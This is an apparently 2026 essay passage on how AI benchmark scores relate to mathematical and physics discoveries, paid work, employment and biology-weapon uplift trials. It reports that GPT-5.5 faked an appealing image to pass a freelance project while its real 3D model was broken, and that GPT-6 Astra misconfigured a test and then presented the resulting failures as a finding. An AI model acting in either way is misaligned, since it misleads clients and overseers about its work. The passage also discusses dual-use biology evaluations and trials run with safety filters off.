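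As models began to pass ordinary courses, researchers wrote harder exams. One was GPQA, the science test with the highest weight in Epoch AI's general component. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 questions with four options each. People with a PhD in a question's subject, or studying for one, got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could use the web and spent over half an hour per question on average.

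GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both of the specialists who checked them got right and most non-specialists got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it at first. GPT-6 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs its *GPQA Diamond* test on new models because it is saturated. GPQA doesn't test original research, which people must do to earn a PhD, though AI companies often call models that score this well "PhD level".

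Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) went further and excluded questions that models could already answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. They first had to test each question on several leading models. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly, and reviewers with graduate degrees reduced these to a public set of 2,500. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set. Other questions involve translating an inscription on a Roman tombstone or counting the pairs of tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird supports. The rules exclude open-ended questions, and every question has a definite answer that is easy to verify.

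In early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%, by OpenAI's o1. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. The early scores were artificially low because the exam was made up of questions that AI models had got wrong, so those models would do badly on it however able they were. Claude also used tools, and some of the questions, which have been public since 2025, may have reached its training data. But these factors are unlikely to account for most of the rise from 25% to 74%. "Humanity's Last Exam" warned in advance that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

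### New results in mathematics

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. The conjecture held that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps, built from polynomials, that send each point in space to another point. It said that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere for such a map, another polynomial map must reverse it. Mathematicians can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote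 that month that this counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to have found it.

OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem, as saying, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment."

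The most famous result was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove it but produced a new result on a related problem, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct". Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By mid-October, AI had proved a weaker version and human experts had managed to understand the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude.

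The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the reasoning.

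Alpöge spent months guiding Claude's work on the proof, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes an account in which Alpöge began with an easier setting, then directed the search to another where two ideas might combine. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge considers crucial. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. Other results needed much less help. Torres reports that OpenAI released 377 in October, most of them from a single prompt.

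Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well "digested" they were, and put this one last. Days before OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement, Tao had warned that an AI solution might spoil that problem "as a source of further advances", since mathematicians value such problems largely for the ideas they generate. A right answer is enough on an exam, but a proof that nobody can follow gives mathematicians little more than that until someone explains it.

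### Calculations and discoveries in physics

In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al., 2025) reported that models could solve few of its research-level problems. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest agent solved 21.

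Most of the problems require adapting a known method to a new case. One requires the four-dimensional equivalent of a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional universe. The solver has to find the paper, change its equations and solve them numerically while avoiding errors at the end points. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted them correctly. Several of Astra's answers to other problems looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

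Each agent ran only once, and with 50 problems a score of 98% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%. The marking also covered only final answers. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked the parts of each solution too. Five models solved between 19% and 74% of problems about what follows when a theory's assumptions change. Tools helped four of them, but they still made conceptual errors and left gaps in their arguments. The two studies used different problems, so the marking may explain only part of the difference in scores.

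Despite Astra's score, AI agents working on their own have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, according to Chandra and colleagues. They point out that a physicist reaches a definite calculation only late in a project, after building a theory, asking a good question about it and turning that question into mathematics. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems get absorbed in details that people find uninteresting. Agents are also bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't quantify any of this and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

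### Forty months from a C+ to a discovery

For AI systems, contests were a step between coursework and research. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems.

| Date | Milestone | Months since January 2023 |
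|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | ChatGPT passes law and MBA finals | 0 |
| August 2024 | Study finds that GPT-4 can pass most of a sample of EPFL courses | 19 |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 30 |
| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | 40 |
| July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 42 |
| September 2026 | Solution of the Navier-Stokes problem | 44 |
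| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 46 |

It took two and a half years to go from the finals to the gold medal, ten more months to reach the unit distance result, and another six to reach the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster should not expect the same intervals in another field. Different models reached these milestones, and the table includes them because we know what happened later. No one could have told from a C+ at Minnesota whether a major discovery was four years away or forty.

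### Understanding or checkable answers

Perhaps the exams measured real understanding, which was patchy in 2023 and deepened as models improved. The models' recent work looks like more than recall. Astra could not have looked up answers to unpublished physics problems. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A student who had learned that much and could combine it in a new way would count as understanding the subject.

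Another possibility is that models do well on exams and proofs because both have answers that can be checked. To train a model to reason, developers have it attempt a problem many times, and a program checks each answer. They then adjust the model to make the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. This is easy to do in mathematics and programming, but there is no program that checks whether a research question is interesting.

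Checking also helps after training, because a model can discard its failed attempts. Suppose each line of the Riemann proof had a one in a million chance of containing an unnoticed mistake. The chance of getting through 17 million lines without one would be about one in 24 million (e⁻¹⁷). Lean detects mistakes, so the model can try again. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lean also played a major role in both OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes and Buckmaster's. In August, a team of Claude agents used it to formalize the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic.

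Checkable answers would explain why mathematics, once models' worst subject, became the field of their greatest successes. Steady growth in understanding, like an exam-taker's, would not. Checkable answers would also explain why agents excel at calculations in physics but have not made comparable discoveries there. But they can't explain why ChatGPT passed its law finals. As Choi and colleagues describe, its developers had trained it on huge amounts of text and then on people's ratings of its responses, and most of the essay questions had no answer that a program could check. Relative to the students, it did better on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions.

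The two explanations are compatible. The early exams probably showed that models could absorb a subject from text, and whether this knowledge then led to discoveries depended largely on whether answers could be checked. If so, a good exam score is a more promising sign in fields where a model can quickly check its answers.

Ideas in laboratory science take longer to check than proofs do. A model can test a thousand steps of a proof in an afternoon, but a biologist with a thousand ideas for making cells resist a virus has to grow the cells, infect them and wait, and the results may still be ambiguous. Medical ideas can be even harder to check. In the Kenyan trial, thousands of patients were too few to give a clear answer. None of the discoveries in the table came from a laboratory, although models have outscored specialists on biology and chemistry questions for some time.

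AI's best-known success in biology also depended on checkable answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized system that could not answer biology exam questions, learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. In a 2020 contest, the organizers checked its predictions against unpublished structures.

However, slow checking delays human scientists too, and laboratory work needs equipment and people. If a model had an excellent idea for an experiment in 2026, we might not find out that it was excellent until 2028. The lack of laboratory breakthroughs is therefore only weak evidence that models understand biology less well than mathematics.

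### How much AI research AI does

AI companies' own research combines both kinds of work. A program can check whether code runs, but finding out whether an idea improves a large model may take weeks of expensive computing, so someone has to choose which ideas to test.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

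Google DeepMind also said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

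Much of the apparent disagreement between the companies is one of emphasis, because they measure different things. Anthropic reports how much of the work its model does, while DeepMind reports whether progress has sped up. A project that Claude led under supervision could easily fall within DeepMind's 88%, because a person steered it, and 45 times as much code does not mean 45 times as much progress.

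DeepMind's position is unclear. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This could be consistent with the October report if improvements are getting harder to find and AI's help is just enough to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two.

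Anthropic's two figures fit the idea that models advance fastest on work that is easy to check. Claude wrote 90% of the code but led only about a quarter of the research, which requires choosing what to try as well as making it work. However, the share of research it led rose from under 1% in six months, so models may not lag in this area for long.

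## From exam scores to paid work and jobs

Anthropic can count how much of its code Claude writes, but most employers have no comparable figure for their own work. Since 2025, researchers have tried to fill this gap by giving AI systems samples of paid work and judging the results. These tests can show whether a model produces finished work that someone would pay for, but not whether people who use the model get more done or whether employers then hire fewer of them.

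### Samples of office and freelance work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure performance "in the real world — not just on academic tests", as one of its researchers says in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The benchmark covers 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. Tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

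In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). A model as good as the professionals, with the same share of ties, would score 57% (14 + 86/2), so the experts clearly preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work.

However, GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. The prompt and its attached files contain what the model needs, apart from facts it can find on the web. The model can't ask the client what they want, and nobody sends the work back for changes. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in early 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the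 results, not that AI can do whole jobs.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 of them from the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. On average, a project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but half cost $200 or less. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

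| AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Manus, the best system at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best result therefore rose from six projects to about 38 in under eight months. Fable 5's rate was first reported as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before testing finished. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%. Results for later models don't seem to be public, but would probably be higher.

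Part of the increase comes from better testing conditions. Early agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticized their work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and still scored under 4%, so better models probably explain much of the rise.

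With an automation rate of 15.8%, trying AI first could cost a client more than hiring a freelancer for every project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. Suppose a client spends that much on each attempt and pays a freelancer the average $632.60 whenever it fails. The expected cost is 150 + 0.842 × 632.60, or about $683 per project, before counting the work of checking the attempt. AI would save money only if attempts were cheaper or the client could tell in advance which projects suited it. Project length would not help much in choosing them, because the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Early agents succeeded mostly at audio work, image generation, report writing and finding data.

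Checking the work is difficult too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would, and adjusted it to match human reviewers' overall pass rate for earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human reviewers' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was badly malformed. Someone had to open the 3D model in the right program to notice.

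### Most of the marks for unfinished work

More than 250 industry experts helped to build Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks (*Agents' Last Exam*, 2026). It covers 55 fields of work that don't involve physical labour, and every task has a verifiable outcome. When the paper appeared in June 2026, AI agents fully completed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks on average.

The public leaderboard uses a broader mix of tasks and gives two easily confused figures for each model. The pass rate is the share of tasks the model completed in full, while the score includes credit for partly completed ones. OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra at launch. This matches the model's score on the original leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, where its pass rate was 34.2%.

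A newer version of the test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122 public tasks instead of 147. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose to 42.6%, but it passed 52 tasks, compared with about 50 before, so most of its apparent improvement probably comes from the removal of tasks it had failed.

Partial credit means less in paid work than in an exam. A set of accounts with 77% of the entries right is of little use until someone finds and corrects the rest.

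Epoch AI saw this when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked each result against the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

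Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If other tasks follow the same pattern, models' scores could rise for years with little effect on who does the work, then have a large effect once the work needs no correction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the remaining tasks. None yet met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general capabilities index.

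### Exam scores and work scores of the same models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for several models on both exam-style questions and tests of work. AutomationBench is one of its tests of professional work. Its figures for Agents' Last Exam include partial credit.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 59.3% | 41.4% |
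| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | not given | 53.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 55.5% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | not given | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 48.7% | 17.4% |

GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, ranks the models in nearly the same order as Agents' Last Exam. But the best and worst models differ by less than four points on GPQA Diamond, while the best completes more than twice as much of AutomationBench as the worst. Humanity's Last Exam is a poorer guide, since GPT-6 Astra scores lowest on it of the four models with results but highest on both tests of work.

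Fable 5 outscored specialists on GPQA Diamond, but on the RLI its work was at least as good as a freelancer's on only about one project in six. The two scores measure different things, since GPQA Diamond counts correct answers and the RLI counts projects that match a professional's, but nobody could have predicted the RLI result from the GPQA Diamond score.

The table includes too few models to establish how well exam scores predict work scores in general. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) test this more systematically in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. Their collection of benchmarks, EconEvals, is based on a US government database that divides the economy into 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. They took some questions from real chatbot conversations. For work that rarely came up in those conversations, they had a language model play a worker and write requests that worker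 might make. Another model then judged the answers of ten AI models.

EconEvals scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the occupations that both cover. Questions that cost less than $1,000 to produce therefore gave a fair indication of how experts would judge much longer work. EconEvals usually predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, but not all the results were statistically significant. This suggests that test questions are somewhat more informative when they resemble the job, though general tests already capture much of the same information.

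This evidence is limited because the ten models were old by 2026 and GDPval is itself a test of self-contained tasks. On the benchmarks made from real conversations, gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model, came first by a clear margin, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have been better at these tasks, but the AI judge may also have favored its style. RLI's experience with an AI judge makes judge bias a serious possibility.

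### Possible time savings and actual use

AI output can save professionals time even when it is worse than their own work. Wan and colleagues estimated how much time by prompting a language model to take the role of a worker, list the steps of a task and predict how many minutes a chatbot would save on each.

For one task, taking restaurant reservations, an earlier method that compares a task with a list of what AI can do estimated a time saving of 80–100%. The step-by-step method estimated 0–25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's systems can't update the waiting list or call customers.

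Even with this stricter method, Wan and colleagues estimate that in 47% of occupations, workers could save at least a quarter of their time on at least half of their tasks. Of the 7,159 tasks with savings this large, 79% had little or no recorded use of Claude. People may use other companies' chatbots for some of these tasks. A task also counted as used only if it reached one in 40,000 work-related conversations, so a task that few people do could fall below that threshold even if all of them used Claude. So 79% probably overstates the gap between possible and actual use, though some gap probably exists.

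The most common reason for small savings was that the task involved physical work. Other tasks required live conversation or constant monitoring, relied on private data, or took place in a company's own software. A model with a higher exam score would face the same obstacles. A company could remove some of them by connecting the model to its systems, but it would first have to trust the model with its data.

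### An experiment with 13 models

A language model estimated all of these savings. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured savings in a randomized experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some participants worked without AI, and the others each used one of 13 models released at different times. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

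Base pay per minute, which depends on speed, was 81% higher with AI than without it, and grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Merali assigned the models at random, so we can be confident that AI caused these improvements.

Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, work that took an hour with GPT-4 would take about 45 minutes with a model released three and a half years later (0.92^3.5 ≈ 0.75). Exam scores rose much more than productivity over roughly the same period, with the best score on GPQA Diamond going from 39% to 96%.

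The gains also depended on the type of task. On analysis and writing, AI raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute. On agentic tasks, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was only $0.34 and could have been due to chance. But the participants used plain chatbots with few tools. Current agents can operate a spreadsheet themselves, so the difference between the two types of task may be much smaller today.

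Most surprisingly, people using the strongest models produced lower-quality analysis and writing than those models did alone. People working alone averaged 3.5 out of 7. The weakest models scored about the same alone, and people using them scored about 4.3. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 alone, and sometimes higher, but people using them also scored about 4.3. These participants would have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

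Members of the public in the UK medical study had the same difficulty, naming the right condition far less often than the chatbots did alone. Merali's participants were doing their own kind of work, so lack of expertise is a less convincing explanation for their results. They may have stopped when the work seemed good enough, or asked for something different from what the graders wanted. Tests of the models alone correctly showed that the models were improving, but did not indicate that the quality of people's work with them would stay the same.

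Merali uses these results to predict that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of work that AI affects, the gain on that work and labour's share of costs:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

The middle figure means that workers will become 175% more productive at the affected tasks. But the economist Daron Acemoglu's method uses the percentage saving in cost, which can't exceed 100%. If people produce 2.75 times as much per hour, the labour cost of each task falls by 64% (1 − 1/2.75). Using 64% gives a prediction of about 7%. Both predictions assume that the 8% annual trend continues and that a half-hour experiment is a good guide to ordinary jobs.

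### Programmers at work

Programming is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers have adopted AI quickly and computers record much of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and coworkers later reversed no greater a share of them. This is good evidence that the extra code was not simply bad, but weaker evidence that the developers got twice as much done, because people told to double a number can split their work into smaller pieces.

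Another 2026 study, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Maggie Yang, looked at software releases and downloads as well as coding. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. A programmer who writes 2.8 times as much code still has to decide what to build, combine it with other people's work and find users who want it. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, AI sped up coding, which was not what held up the rest of the work.

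A 30% increase in releases would still be remarkable in most industries. Whether it leads to fewer programmers depends on how much more software people want, which neither study measured.

### Radiologists since 2016

The best-known prediction that AI would replace a profession was about radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

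Demand for radiologists has grown in the ten years since. The journalist Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that his prediction had been about image analysis alone, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

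Hinton was more accurate about the technology than about the jobs. In the Swedish trial of breast screening, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% while finding more cancers. But reading images took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a study Mousa cites. Even if AI removed 44% of all their reading, it would free about 16% of their working hours (0.36 × 0.44). If demand for their work grew by 3% a year, the extra work would fill those hours within six years.

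This shows that an AI system can match specialists at a central part of their job without reducing their number. AI may still have affected jobs in radiology, because hospitals might have needed even more radiologists without it.

### Lawyers, doctors and young workers

Lawyers also have not suffered an obvious loss of jobs since GPT-4 passed the bar exam. The National Association for Law Placement reported that 93.4% of 2024 law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest rate it had recorded. The national system that places new US doctors in residencies offered a record 43,237 positions in 2025.

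These figures are weak evidence of AI's effect. Demand for legal services rises and falls with the economy, and the number of residency places depends heavily on public funding and hospitals' budgets. Both figures also predate the most capable agents. But they do rule out the simplest prediction, that once a model passed the licensing exam, new graduates would soon be without work.

The clearest warning that AI may reduce employment comes from data on young workers in other occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of young software developers fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held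 steady or grew.

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic could also have contributed to the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed this by comparing workers within the same company, so a firm that cut all its staff equally would not produce the result. The decline also remained when they left out technology firms. But a company short of money may stop hiring beginners in some occupations sooner than in others, with or without AI. AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline, but the study doesn't prove it.

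A Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), found no such effect. It surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. On average, chatbots had not changed pay or hours by more than about 1%. The Danish survey recorded which workers used AI, whereas the American study inferred it from their occupations. But an average across workers of all ages could hide a loss among the youngest, and people who never got hired would not appear as workers using AI. Both studies cover a period before agents could do much work on their own.

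Freelancers are easier to study because clients can stop hiring them immediately. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. In occupations such as writing and editing, the number of jobs per freelancer fell by about 2% and monthly earnings by about 5%, relative to less affected occupations. Because ChatGPT's release was sudden, these losses can be attributed to AI with more confidence than the decline in entry-level hiring can.

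OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance work has since shifted between services rather than simply disappearing, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from this conclusion, and larger budgets for some projects don't help freelancers whose kind of work has disappeared.

The best evidence of lost work concerns writers and, less certainly, young programmers. GPT-4's exam results would have suggested lawyers instead, because it did far better on the bar exam than in programming contests or English literature. Clients can replace a freelance writer and companies can decide not to hire a junior programmer without asking a regulator, but neither can let a model sign a court filing.

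## From knowledge tests to dangerous capability

Licensing rules protect some lawyers' and doctors' jobs, but they don't restrain someone who wants to use a model to cause harm. When models began to match experts on science tests, many people feared the models would give such a person expert help. The most direct evidence comes from biology, because researchers there have run trials of what beginners can do with a model. In hacking, the evidence comes from contests and from flaws models find in real software.

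### What the biology tests ask

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote questions that border on hazardous knowledge or cover what a person would have to learn before it, and removed anything sensitive. The test is therefore safe to publish, but a model could answer every question correctly without showing any hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) adds that the biology questions test facts rather than the ability to carry out a long task, and that a model may find the right option through shortcuts.

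In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four openly available models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, where guessing would yield 25%. The top two were 0.1 points apart. Qwen3-Coder, a model designed for programming, scored 83%, so doing well on the test evidently doesn't require much specialised ability.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder and closer to practice. It tests the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which include images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies all the true ones and no others. A random guess on a question with five statements has a 1 in 32 (2⁵) chance of being correct.

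*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts averaged 22% on the VCT questions, even with internet access and 15 to 30 minutes per question. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

Models did worse when they had to write their own answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reported that every model tested beat the human average of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions. But on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI had removed the multiple-choice options from the protocol questions to make them harder and more realistic. The two sets also covered different subjects, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

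### Beginners with AI on written tasks

The first trials found little uplift. OpenAI tested 100 people on planning tasks and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a slight advantage over using the internet, and this advantage could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, contrasts these results with the much larger effect that Zhang, Knight and colleagues found with models from 2025.

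The study had two groups of beginners. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, worked on longer computer-based tasks, usually one each. AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

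Beginners with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, everyone received the key research paper at the start, which probably reduced the benefit of using AI. The models alone usually did better than the beginners using them, as in the studies of patients and consultants. About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

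So few people answered the written questions that the size of the effect is uncertain. But there is little doubt that these models helped beginners answer hard biology questions, since the models could answer many of them alone.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI also helps with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete tasks that stand in for steps in virus research. They received safety training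 but no technical instruction.

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The table compares the trial with two written tests from the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues. Different people took part in the two studies, but they had access to many of the same models.

| Task | Beginners without AI | Beginners with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
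| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 55.3% | 68.8% | not tested |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% | not tested |

AI raised beginners' scores on the written tests from far below the experts' scores to above them, but it made no significant difference to whether beginners finished the laboratory work.

However, nine completions are too few to rule out a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. There were also some signs that AI helped, since a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a slight hindrance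 or a large benefit, but probably not with a difference close to the fivefold one on the VCT.

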